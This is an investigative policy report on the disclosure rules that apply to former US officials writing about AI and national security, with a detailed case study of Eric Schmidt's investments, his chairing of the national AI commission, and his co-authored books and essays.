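# Financial and corporate ties of former officials who write on AGI and national security

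## What counts as a tie, and what the rules require authors to disclose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Frontier laboratories are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In recent years, several former US officials have written books, essays and newspaper articles on what AGI would mean for national security. Many use a race framing, which presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win, and so put speed and spending first. They usually recommend more federal research money, faster government procurement of AI systems and weapons, or export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

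Some of these authors also have a stake in the business they write about. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national commission on AI that reported to Congress in 2021. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency. Will Hurd was a CIA officer and then a congressman, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Under President Biden, Jake Sullivan was national security adviser and Ben Buchanan advised the White House on AI. All six have had a documented link of some kind to an AI company or an investor. It is harder to establish whether those links explain what they write.

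### Why a former official's word carries weight

Most readers accept past government office as a credential without checking it. Someone who has briefed a president on China has seen how governments make national security decisions, and editors and congressional committees treat that experience as expertise.

Contacts matter too, and federal ethics law restricts them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, a former official can break the law by silently sitting in on a company's meeting with her old agency, because her presence alone may count as an attempt to influence it. One factor that counts against her is having supervised the agency employees at the meeting.

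Readers tend to assume that a former intelligence chief who sounds alarmed has seen alarming classified evidence. They cannot check this, because the author could not publish such evidence and might write much the same paragraph without having seen any. Knowledge gained in office also goes out of date, since AI capabilities change within months. Because the strongest models are inside companies, a former official with current knowledge of them may have it through a company tie. This is the best argument for such ties, and it deserves some weight, because a rule that kept everyone with a tie out of the debate would also keep out many of the people who know the technology.

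Finally, many of these authors could return to government. Serving officials, foreign governments and investors have a reason to listen to someone who may hold a senior post after the next election.

### The kinds of tie

In this report, a tie is a documented financial or corporate link between an author and a company or investor. Ties differ considerably in what the holder stands to gain or lose.

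| Tie | What the holder can gain | What the holder can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, directly or through a fund | A higher price if the company wins contracts or raises money | The value of the holding, which is hard to sell early if the company is private |
| Board seat | Fees, often stock, and a say in the company | The seat; a director also owes the company a legal duty of loyalty |
| Paid advice | A fee or retainer, sometimes equity | The next renewal |
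| Employment | Salary, equity, promotion | The job, and some freedom to publish |
| Funding of an institute | Budget and staff, and indirectly a salary | The next grant |
| Co-authorship | Access, technical knowledge, a larger audience | The relationship |

Co-authorship is the only tie on the list that need not involve money. It counts because the company gains a former official's name on its argument. Among shareholders, a person who chooses to invest in a particular start-up is in a different position from a passive investor in a fund whose managers choose the companies, even if both would profit from the same defence contract.

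None of these ties proves that an author's advice is biased. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a judgement made for others, whether or not it does. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described a dispute over foreign funding of think tanks in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*. In that dispute, Representative Jackie Speier said that the money might not distort what witnesses told Congress, but that members needed to know about it to judge for themselves. Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly cautions with its disclosure form for outside contributors that an answer on the form does not always suggest a conflict. An author with a large holding in a defence company may be right about China, and may have bought the shares because he already believed what he now writes.

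### Rules for people in office

The strictest US rule is a criminal statute, *18 USC 208*. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Taking part includes making a recommendation or giving advice, so an adviser with no decision-making power can still break the rule. The statute also covers the financial interests of certain people and organisations affiliated with the official. An official negotiating for a private job must also step aside from matters that affect the prospective employer (Open Casebook, *Revolving Doors*).

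The scope of the rules depends heavily on the term "particular matter". The Department of Health and Human Services explains in its training material, *Definition of Particular Matter*, that the term covers decisions focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, but not broad policy options directed at a large and diverse group. Advice to give a contract to a named software company is therefore plainly covered, while advice that the United States should spend far more on AI research probably is not, even though an adviser who owns AI companies could profit from it. The boundary is not sharp, because the government reads the term broadly and a proposal aimed at a handful of AI developers might concern an identifiable class.

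The statute also binds special government employees, who are part-time or temporary federal advisers subject to some but not all of the ethics rules for full-time officials. The category is meant to let the government use advisers who keep their outside jobs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senator Seeks Response From DOD Over Potential Office of Strategic Capital Conflict*, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in 2023 that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which helps technology developers find investors, had hired special government employees who still worked for defence consulting and investment firms.

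Members of outside advisory boards also come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Warren (2022) described the Pentagon's obligations under the Act in a letter to the defence secretary. Congress passed it partly because such boards lacked adequate oversight, and it requires them to work in the open. The department must review members' interests against the conflict rules. It treats members as special government employees and has them sign a statement withdrawing from particular matters that could affect the interests they have reported. Breaching the criminal conflict-of-interest statute can bring up to five years in prison or a civil penalty, which was capped at $110,107 per infraction when Warren wrote.

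Under *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*, an agency can waive the ban for an advisory committee member if it certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The best-connected experts in a new technology are likely to be the ones an agency most wants to keep.

The public can see only some of these disclosures. Senior full-time officials file financial disclosure reports that anyone may request. Most part-time advisers file confidential reports with government ethics staff, as Schmidt did when he chaired the AI commission. Warren has proposed a law that would require agencies to post ethics and recusal information for committee members and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other government employees.

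### Rules after office

A second criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, limits how officials may approach their former colleagues after leaving government. Its permanent ban covers only matters that involve specific parties and on which the former employee worked personally and substantially. She may not contact or appear before a federal employee about such a matter on someone else's behalf and with intent to influence. A contract or an enforcement case would qualify, but a general argument about competition with China would not.

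Senior officials also face a cooling-off period. For one year they may not represent anyone before their former agency on any matter, according to NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees*. *Text of Regulation*, a federal ethics outline, puts the period at two years for "very senior" officials, such as cabinet secretaries.

The Code of Federal Regulations exempts public commentary from the permanent ban, including anything in a newspaper, periodical or similar widely available publication. In one of its examples, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission helps to review a merger, then leaves to work for a trade association with an interest in the outcome. She may write a newspaper opinion piece on the association's behalf arguing for a particular result in that case, and the exemption does not require her to tell readers who employs her. The ban also allows former officials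 to help behind the scenes. In another example, a former contract administrator joins the contractor and writes a paper advising her new bosses on whom to approach at her old agency and what to tell them, which is lawful as long as she does not make the approach herself.

Lobbying law has the same gap. Lobbyists must register and report their clients, but the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* of the terms in the Lobbying Disclosure Act exclude from lobbying contacts any speech, article or publication distributed to the public, testimony to Congress, and work on a federal advisory committee. To count as a lobbyist, a person must make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying activities over three months. Someone who advises companies but leaves the lobbying contacts to others does not meet the definition.

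This distinction caused a dispute in 2025, when the former defence secretary Lloyd Austin started a strategic advisory firm. Austin had promised at his confirmation not to become a lobbyist. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Bipartisan Warren, Scott (Fla.) Letter Questions Biden Defense Secretary's Decision to Launch*, called the business a "lobbying firm" in its headline and a "strategic advisory firm" in its text. The two kinds of firm have very different legal duties, and an outsider would struggle to tell which kind Austin's is.

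### What witnesses must tell the House

Testimony to the House of Representatives is the main occasion on which a former official with no current post must say something in public about outside interests. Under the "Truth in Testimony" rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes it, a non-government witness must supply:

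- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any foreign government money, that the witness or the body he represents has received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing;
- whether he is a fiduciary, such as a director, officer, adviser or resident agent, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee must publish the answers no later than a day after the witness appears.

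The fiduciary question dates from 2021. Before then, witnesses could avoid reporting their employers' contracts by declaring that they spoke for themselves. Sludge's *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (2021) gave the example of Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and credited the change to Representative Katie Porter.

Schmidt's own form gives a fair idea of what witnesses now disclose under the rule. When he appeared before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in May 2023, he stated in *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023) that he represented the Special Competitive Studies Project, a charity he chairs. He reported no relevant federal grants or contracts for himself or the charity. In answer to the fiduciary question, he wrote that he had "numerous investments" and was a director, officer or adviser of companies "including but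 not limited to" four that he named, among them the defence software company Rebellion Defense. The form shows that these interests exist, but not how large they are, which other companies are involved, or whether the named companies sell to the government, since the question about contracts covers only the witness and the organization he represents. Schmidt appears to have disclosed more than he had to, because the rule does not cover shares.

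Committees also word the question differently. The *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* that Ramzanali (2025) filed with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early June 2025 listed advisers among the fiduciaries. The committee's form of the same name that Evans (2025) signed three weeks later defined a fiduciary as someone "authorized to act on behalf of or for the benefit of" an interested entity. A paid adviser with no authority to act for a company might honestly tick "no" on the later form, although the House rule still names advisers. Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues, reporting for the Investigative Reporting Workshop, found that expert witnesses with potential conflicts often disclosed far less than the law required. Their investigation concerned foreign government money and predates the fiduciary question, so it shows that the form was weakly enforced but shows nothing about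 AI companies.

### What publishers ask

When former officials write a book or essay rather than testify, they have to disclose only what the publisher asks for. Publishers' requirements vary more than their prestige would suggest.

Foreign Affairs, which publishes many former officials, asks authors for a note on their current and past positions, recent publications and relevant experience. It tells contributors that it has no fact checkers and relies on them for accuracy, and it requires them to affirm that no AI tool wrote any of the text. The submission guidelines do not mention financial interests, though the editors may well ask about them in private. The note would reveal a current job or board seat, but an author could follow the guidelines without disclosing shares.

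The New York Times has stricter written rules. According to its *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, guest writers should avoid any conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, and follow the paper's ethics policies. They must also explain the background that connects them to their argument and, once the paper accepts an essay, supply a source for each factual assertion. The paper still publishes people with a stake in their subject, although the rule on conflicts, taken literally, would exclude most of them. For example, it once ran an essay on gig work by the chief executive of Uber, under a headline that stated his job.

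No public rule has been found on what the Wall Street Journal requires outside contributors to disclose. According to the paper's *About Us* page, the opinion section operates separately from the newsroom. *WSJ's editorial page had disclosure problems in 2012* (Roush, 2012) relayed a finding by the watchdog group Media Matters that the Journal had run opinion pieces by 12 advisers to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign without disclosing that role. Media Matters is a partisan critic of conservative outlets and the episode is old, so the finding is weak evidence of how the Journal now treats contributors who invest in AI.

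Stricter rules are not rare, even outside scholarly journals. The Washington Examiner (2026) asks writers to disclose any conflict of interest in the cover letter for an opinion piece. The Yale Journal of International Affairs, which is in the same field as Foreign Affairs but much smaller, requires authors to disclose financial conflicts to its editors and may take down the work of those who do not. Brookings has outside contributors complete its form whatever the length of the piece, and tells them to disclose if in doubt. The *Disclosure Policy* of WEAI, an economists' association, requires a statement even from authors with nothing to declare, so a missing statement can't be taken to mean that an author has no conflicts.

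Disclosing a tie to an editor is not enough, because readers also need to know about it. In 2021 the editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, considered a dispute over a Washington Post opinion piece by a director of the arms maker Raytheon. The board thought that a tie need not bar an author, and that the best remedy was to address the conflict in the piece itself. It cited the Uber essay as a model.

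### Three questions for each case

The rules leave so much to the author and the editor that each case has to be examined separately, using the same three questions.

1. Did the view come before the tie? If an official argued for chip controls years before a laboratory hired him, the laboratory's money did not create the opinion. Dated speeches and articles can settle this fairly well. They cannot rule out every influence, because companies tend to recruit people who already agree with them, and an official may have a future employer in mind while still in office.

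2. Does the advice favour the company or investor concerned? The answer has to name a route, such as a contract, a subsidy or a rule that hampers a competitor. Chip export controls are a good test, because they cost American chipmakers sales while they may protect American laboratories from Chinese rivals. The same recommendation can serve one author's interest and damage another's. Where it would cost the author's own company or client money, it is a statement against interest and counts as evidence against bias.

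3. Was the reader told? A sentence beneath the article that names the company does most for the reader. "Advises technology companies" does much less, and an entry on a House form or a confidential filing does nothing for someone who has only the essay in front of them.

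## Eric Schmidt's AI investments while he chaired the national AI commission

Eric Schmidt held two government advisory posts while his venture capital firm invested in companies that sold AI to the Pentagon. In the better known post, he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, from 2018 until it closed in 2021. According to the *Preface* to its final report, Congress wanted recommendations to "advance the development" of AI for national security, and also asked about foreign competition, research funding, the risks of military use and ethics. Given those instructions, the commissioners would probably have called for more AI under any chair.

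Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Four worked for large technology companies: Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The commission also included a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and members from two universities. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted". She objected that its members were drafting policy and legislation that could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

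Schmidt also led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020. Guyer reported in The American Prospect that Schmidt and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, chose the other members together. Schmidt visited some 100 military installations and pressed officials to adopt AI, new software and cloud computing. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he took the post. In 2017 Google won a $17 million Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Schmidt said he had played no part in getting it.

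### What the commission asked for, and what it got

The commissioners approved their 756-page final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work introduced it with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which concerns AI in general rather than AGI and plainly frames AI as a race: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". They also wanted perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking.

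The commissioners' main request was for non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026, as Peterson (2021) explained in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*. Five doublings that end at $32 billion start from about $1 billion, so the request amounted to roughly a 32-fold increase. Press accounts often make it sound smaller by describing it as doubling funding to $32 billion. The commissioners also asked Congress to raise the Pentagon's annual AI research budget from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. The two targets add up to $40 billion, which is probably the source of the "down payment" figure. Peterson read the $40 billion as an annual sum, although the letter gives no period.

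Groups outside the commission also made large requests of this kind. A few months earlier, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2020) that his group wanted $25 billion a year for AI research by 2025. The White House was then planning to spend $2 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2022.

The commissioners supplied draft legislation with their proposals, and Congress took up some of it. They reported that lawmakers had adopted a number of their early recommendations in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary* says the following year's act implemented "a number of" them. With Honor, a group that lobbied for the 2022 act, said the final bill included seven commission priorities that it had supported. Schmidt has claimed a much larger effect, saying that the commission helped to get one bill "modified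 by $200 billion" and that a parallel team had a similar effect on secret spending.

The government never provided most of the research money that the commission recommended. It spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The commission had called for $16 billion that year. Any estimate of what Schmidt gained from the commission's report therefore has to start from the recommendations that Congress acted on, which do not include the headline funding figure.

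### The investments

In October 2022, CNBC and Protocol published investigations of Schmidt's investments during his time as chair. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew on both in a letter to the defence secretary that December. Citing Protocol, she wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI-focused companies. That total includes other people's money, so it does not measure his own stake.

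PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* relayed a different count from another news report: at least 57 AI investments by Schmidt's venture funds and by funds in which he has a stake. This is also a loose measure, because he may have no say in what some of those funds buy. Three companies matter more than the totals:

- **Rebellion Defense** makes AI software for the military and intelligence agencies. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in it, and he sat on its board.
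- **Duality Technologies** also took money from Innovation Endeavors. It won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt still chaired the commission.
- **Beacon** uses AI in supply chain products for freight shippers. Schmidt invested in it personally and disclosed the stake to the government, but nobody publicly connected it to his board work until CNBC did.

Rebellion is the most telling of the three because its business depended on the kind of spending Schmidt was recommending. According to Guyer, Schmidt left Alphabet in June 2019, after Google engineers had protested against the drone contract, and predicted that new technology companies would appear with values closer to the military's. A month later his firm invested in Rebellion. Its founders had come largely from a Pentagon software unit that Schmidt had urged Congress to expand, and they told investors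 that their knowledge of the Pentagon gave them a head start. The company raised $63 million in 2019 from backers including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. It later funded research at CSIS that urged the defence sector to use more machine learning. CSIS said it stood behind the independence of its scholars.

| Date | Schmidt's public role | Investment or contract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Chairs the Defense Innovation Board | Google wins the $17 million drone contract | Guyer |
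| July 2019 | Chairs the board and the commission | Innovation Endeavors invests in Rebellion, a month after he leaves Alphabet | Guyer |
| November 2020 | Chairs the commission | Rebellion wins a place in an Air Force data-sharing programme | Guyer |
| Before the commission closes in 2021 | Chairs the commission | Duality wins DARPA contracts | Warren |
| March 2021 | Presents the final report and its $40 billion request | Innovation Endeavors has already backed Rebellion | Schmidt and Work; Guyer |
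| October 2022 | Has left both posts | CNBC connects the Beacon stake to his board work | Warren |

The dates show that Schmidt held both roles at once, but none of these sources reports that he steered any contract to a company he owned.

### How much the $950 million award was worth

Warren, again citing Protocol, wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion "to receive up to $950 million in contracts" for its Advanced Battle Management System, which is meant to pass information quickly between forces. This is the largest number in the case and the most misleading, because a reader could easily take it to mean that a start-up backed by Schmidt had won nearly a billion dollars.

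The contract Rebellion won in November 2020 gave it permission to bid for Air Force orders. This type of contract sets a maximum value, in this case "up to" $950 million, and leaves the actual orders for later. Redwire, a space company that won a place in the same programme, told its investors that all the winning companies shared the $950 million ceiling and would compete for individual orders. The Pentagon's notice for one group of winners, reprinted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described their contracts as a chance "to compete for future efforts".

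By late 2022, Rebellion had won only "several million dollars" of military contracts, at most about one percent of the ceiling, according to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington's most connected military tech startup* (2022). Guyer also wrote the Vox investigation, so the two accounts of Rebellion are not independent. But he was a critic of the company and had every reason to report a larger figure if he had one. The company was in trouble by then. *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022) introduced an interview with Guyer by comparing Rebellion to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

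Schmidt still had a conflict of interest despite the small sales, because the conflict depends on what he stood to gain when he gave his advice. In 2020 and 2021, an investor in Rebellion could reasonably hope that the Air Force award would grow, and a place on a large military programme can raise a start-up's valuation before it has delivered anything. The sales do, however, rule out the claim that Schmidt's company collected $950 million of public money.

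### EPIC's lawsuit and the 38-page disclosure

The public learned about much of the commission's work only because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in 2019. EPIC had asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, and the commission had failed to act. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that the commission at first refused to meet its obligations under two open-government laws, and that a court ordered it to open its meetings and records.

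EPIC won twice in the lawsuit that forced the commission to release records and hold meetings in public, and it obtained thousands of pages. The commissioners later listed transparency as one of their two guiding principles, citing five public sessions and more than 2,500 released pages, but their preface does not mention the lawsuit.

The government withheld Schmidt's entire ethics disclosure, which the records showed was 38 pages long. Such forms are usually no longer than about a dozen pages, according to EPIC (2021), and Guyer reported that most of the other commissioners filed between 7 and 11. Winters used other sources to list some of Schmidt's interests, including the AI companies SandboxAQ and Abacus.AI, the data firm Civis Analytics and a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D.E. Shaw.

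One would expect a billionaire who reports his investments properly to file a long form, so its length is reasonable evidence of compliance and only weak evidence of wrongdoing. The form's secrecy matters more, because ethics officials could compare Schmidt's holdings with the commission's proposals but members of Congress and the press could not.

### Warren's questions

Warren's letter asked the Pentagon to answer ten questions by 17 January 2023. She asked whether it had given Schmidt or any other member a waiver from the ethics rules, whether it had asked anyone to sell investments, and whether it had known what Innovation Endeavors owned. She also asked whether officials had advised Schmidt to step aside from any matter because of Beacon, and whether anyone else had complained. Roma Laster, a former employee of the Defense Innovation Board, had already raised concerns about how close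 Schmidt was to the Pentagon.

No public reply has turned up. A July 2023 press release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) lists the letter among her past actions but mentions no answer. That September, she used Schmidt as an example in a separate letter about Pentagon advisers whose work might benefit their outside employers. She wrote that Schmidt had himself described using "connections from the National Security Commission on AI" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). The Pentagon may have answered her questions privately, but without those answers, nobody outside the department can tell whether Schmidt ever stepped aside from a decision.

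Warren presented her Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act as the remedy. She and Representative Pramila Jayapal had reintroduced the bill in December 2020, according to *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), from Warren's office. It would have required agencies to publish recusals, which would have settled some of her questions. It would have done less about the spending recommendations, which were probably too broad for the ethics laws to cover.

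### Chips and China

The commission also wanted public money for chip factories, and Schmidt got more of what he asked for on this issue. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reconstructs Schmidt's part in the law from meeting records, emails and lobbying filings. Senator Chuck Schumer said in 2019 that Schmidt had given him input on an early version. In 2021 Schmidt told the magazine Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting a later version through the Senate.

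The same investigation listed his network's investments in chip companies. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron, TSMC and others, and an investment firm he had founded held nearly a million shares in Navitas Semiconductor. Schmidt also had close ties to America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund that hoped to attract government money. A press release that the fund later removed had named him as one of the fund's directors and main funders.

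The Tech Transparency Project wrote that Schmidt and his allies were getting ready to "cash in", which goes further than its evidence. When it published in July 2023, the Commerce Department had not yet awarded the money in question, and America's Frontier Fund said that it had neither applied for nor received any. Proceeds from a foundation's shares also go to its charitable work, not to its founder. The records do show that Schmidt pressed hard for a law while his investment firm owned assets that the law could help.

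In 2019, a non-profit that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with a large portfolio of AI companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* drew this from tax filings. Two years later, the commission Schmidt chaired described Hillhouse in its final report as a "$60 billion behemoth" when discussing the competition the West faced.

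Schmidt's warnings about China ran against his interest in this stake, since American policy that restrained Chinese AI companies would tend to lower its value. This is only limited evidence that he wasn't talking up the Chinese threat to make money. The stake belonged to a non-profit and was tiny beside the $2 billion that he and his partners had in AI companies. An investor can also own Chinese and American companies at once and expect to do well from both.

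According to the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt gave stark warnings in Washington while doing friendly business in Beijing. He flew to China in November 2019, two weeks after he and Work had warned Congress about Chinese AI in an interim report. According to a summary by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he told a former deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. He and Work also used the word "competitor" in Washington, so the contrast is partly one of tone. But the summary also quotes him as saying that the United States should let China develop AI, which is harder to reconcile with the commission's goal of keeping the United States two generations ahead in chipmaking.

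The trip raised a separate ethics problem. Beforehand, an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private philanthropic venture, asked the commission's research director to suggest people whom Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity". The director was "happy to help out". Ethics rules bar special government employees from having subordinates do private work on official time. This rule is much more specific than those on spending advice, and a breach would be easier to prove. But the emails do not show what the commission's staff then did, and the government blacked out the names of the people who received the later tasks. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project's questions.

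### The case for Schmidt

Schmidt's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that Schmidt had volunteered his time under both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". The spokesperson also described him as one of many successful executives trying to fix America's shortcomings in technology. The known facts support the claim about disclosure. Schmidt filed a long disclosure form and told the government about Beacon, and no court or agency is publicly known to have found that he broke an ethics rule.

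Schmidt was partly open about his double role. At the commission's first public event, in November 2019, he sat beside a Google executive and the general who had run the drone programme, and joked, "I work with and for both of them."

His defenders can also point out that lawmakers wanted people from the industry. Mac Thornberry, a Republican committee chairman, nominated Schmidt and must have known that a former head of Google owned technology shares. Few people in 2018 had run a large AI company, and nearly all who had were rich because of it. Steve Chien, the commissioner from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Defense One (*US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021) that the country needed academia, industry, defence contractors and small businesses.

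The commission also had some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Work said members watched for conflicts in their meetings and kept discussion away from particular commercial interests. The 15 members had to reach agreement, and several were not affiliated with a technology company. Horvitz and Moore abstained from voting on chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 11 contains the request for research money.

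Those abstentions reflect well on the commission but poorly on Schmidt. Two employees of large companies thought that voting on the funding chapter would look wrong, yet neither VentureBeat nor Defense One mentions an abstention by the chair, who held Alphabet shares and whose firm was investing in defence AI. Lawyers may have advised him that he did not need to abstain, and that advice may well have been correct, given how broad the recommendations were.

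### The three questions applied to Schmidt

Schmidt supported military AI before he made his defence investments. He was urging AI on the Pentagon from 2016, three years before Rebellion existed, and in 2017 he co-wrote an opinion piece calling for more government funding of science. He probably backed Rebellion because he already believed the military should buy more AI. His tie to Google is harder to rule out as an influence. He joined the company in 2001 and still had what Fortune called a "huge holding" in Alphabet in 2020, so he has no record of opinions on AI policy from a time when he had no money in the industry.

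Whether the commission's advice favoured Schmidt's investments depends on the recommendation, and the link is clearest for military AI. More Pentagon spending on it would enlarge the market for Rebellion, and so would the commissioners' refusal to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. Civilian research money would reach his companies less directly, because much of it goes to universities. University-led teams won all of the first five national AI research institutes.

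The commissioners also warned that a few companies were coming to dominate AI, and they proposed shared public computing for researchers, which could weaken Alphabet's position. This comes close to a statement against Schmidt's financial interest, though a weak one, because the same policy would help the start-ups in his portfolio and might bring business to Google's cloud division.

Readers were told little about Schmidt's investments. The commission's list of members gives his affiliation as "Schmidt Futures" and mentions no investments. In July 2022, the Wall Street Journal's editorial writers attacked the chip bill as corporate welfare. Schmidt replied in a letter that called the bill "vital" but did not mention his financial interest, according to the Tech Transparency Project. That December, Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine critical of high military spending, complained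 that The Atlantic had published Schmidt and Work on AI and defence without disclosing that both invested in the field. The Atlantic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Rebellion was more open about its connection to Schmidt than these publications were. Its website showed his photograph beside a link to his profile at the Defense Innovation Board.

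## Schmidt's writing with Kissinger, Milley and Alexandr Wang

After the AI commission closed in 2021, Schmidt continued to write about AI and national security, usually with a co-author. He wrote two books with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and an essay with General Mark Milley, who had retired in 2023 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 2025 he published a strategy paper with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. He also founded a drone company in these years, and by late 2026 the Pentagon was ordering its drones by the thousand.

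### The two books with Kissinger

In *The Age of AI* (2021), Schmidt, Kissinger and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI weapons posed a dilemma because "keeping up research and development is essential for national survival". The word "dilemma" suggests that they saw danger in the weapons as well as in falling behind. They expected AGI to need so much computing power that only a few well-funded organisations could build it, and they raised the possibility of letting only approved organisations operate it.

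*AI Warlords and the Military-Industrial Complex* (Transcend Media Service, 2025) quotes these passages and interprets the book as advice to go to war with China, but the quoted passages do not advise war. The article also says that Schmidt owns Rebellion Defense, but his venture firm was only one of several investors, so the article's claims need checking.

Schmidt stood to gain financially from both of the book's ideas. More military AI could bring business to Rebellion. If governments restricted AGI to approved operators, Alphabet, in which he had a large holding, would probably be one of them. But people with no shares in AI also want to limit who can run dangerous systems, so the overlap between his financial interests and the book's ideas is weak evidence of bias.

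*Genesis* was published in 2024, the year after Kissinger died, under the names of Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. It is mostly about how people should live alongside very capable AI, and less about what governments should buy. Schmidt and Mundie had both held senior posts at companies with a large stake in frontier AI, though a past job is a weaker tie than shares or a current post.

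### The essay with Milley

*America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) is much more specific about procurement. It argued that autonomous weapons and algorithms would dominate future wars and that the United States was unprepared for them. Most of its evidence came from Ukraine, where a simple drone could cost as little as $500 and ten of them together could immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. Defending against such weapons often costs more than using them. Milley and Schmidt wrote that Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost no more than $100 million, while intercepting it cost more than $2 billion.

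They also framed the issue as a race, writing that America's adversaries were "in many ways, in the lead" and that the Chinese company DJI made about 70 percent of the world's commercial drones. They argued that if China invaded Taiwan, unmanned weapons might be the only way to hit enough landing craft in time.

Milley and Schmidt's main remedy was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. They wanted shorter contracts in place of ten-year procurement cycles, and a wider range of suppliers. Five large contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, received over 30 percent of the Pentagon's contract money in 2022, while venture-backed companies won less than one percent of its contracts in 2023. They thought these shares should be "far more equal". They doubted that traditional defence firms would design the next generation of small, cheap drones, and expected it to come from start-ups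 with government support.

Some of their advice would restrain the industry, although none of it would stop the Pentagon from buying more drones. They wanted AI weapons to stay under human command and undergo continuous testing, and they supported talks with China on the risks. The essay is also more balanced than a sales pitch because it includes this advice and warns that AI warfare could, in the worst case, endanger humanity.

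Directly after the passage on start-ups, the authors added in brackets: "One of us, Schmidt, has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies." This disclosure appeared where the conflict arose and was a clear improvement on The Atlantic's 2022 article, which had disclosed nothing. But "investor" understated Schmidt's role, since he had founded a company to make the kind of weapon he was recommending.

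The magazine's author note did not mention that company either. It identified Schmidt as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project and former head of Google, and gave Milley's posts at Princeton and Georgetown. Such a short note lists only a few positions, so it does not show whether Milley also did paid work for companies.

Bay (2024), in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, pointed out that the essay's main theme was not new, but he welcomed the essay because Milley and Schmidt were famous enough for the major media to notice. Co-authorship is a tie even without payment because it brings that attention.

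### Schmidt's drone company

Schmidt met Ukrainian officials in 2022 and founded the company in 2023 under the name White Stork, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine*. Forbes revealed the company in January 2024. Gizmodo's *Former Google CEO Gets Into the AI-Powered Kamikaze Drone Business* relayed the news that Schmidt hoped to sell attack drones to Ukraine. He then changed the company's name and sped up its work. It tested drones at his family office in California and on the front line, according to UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*, a reprint of a later Forbes article.

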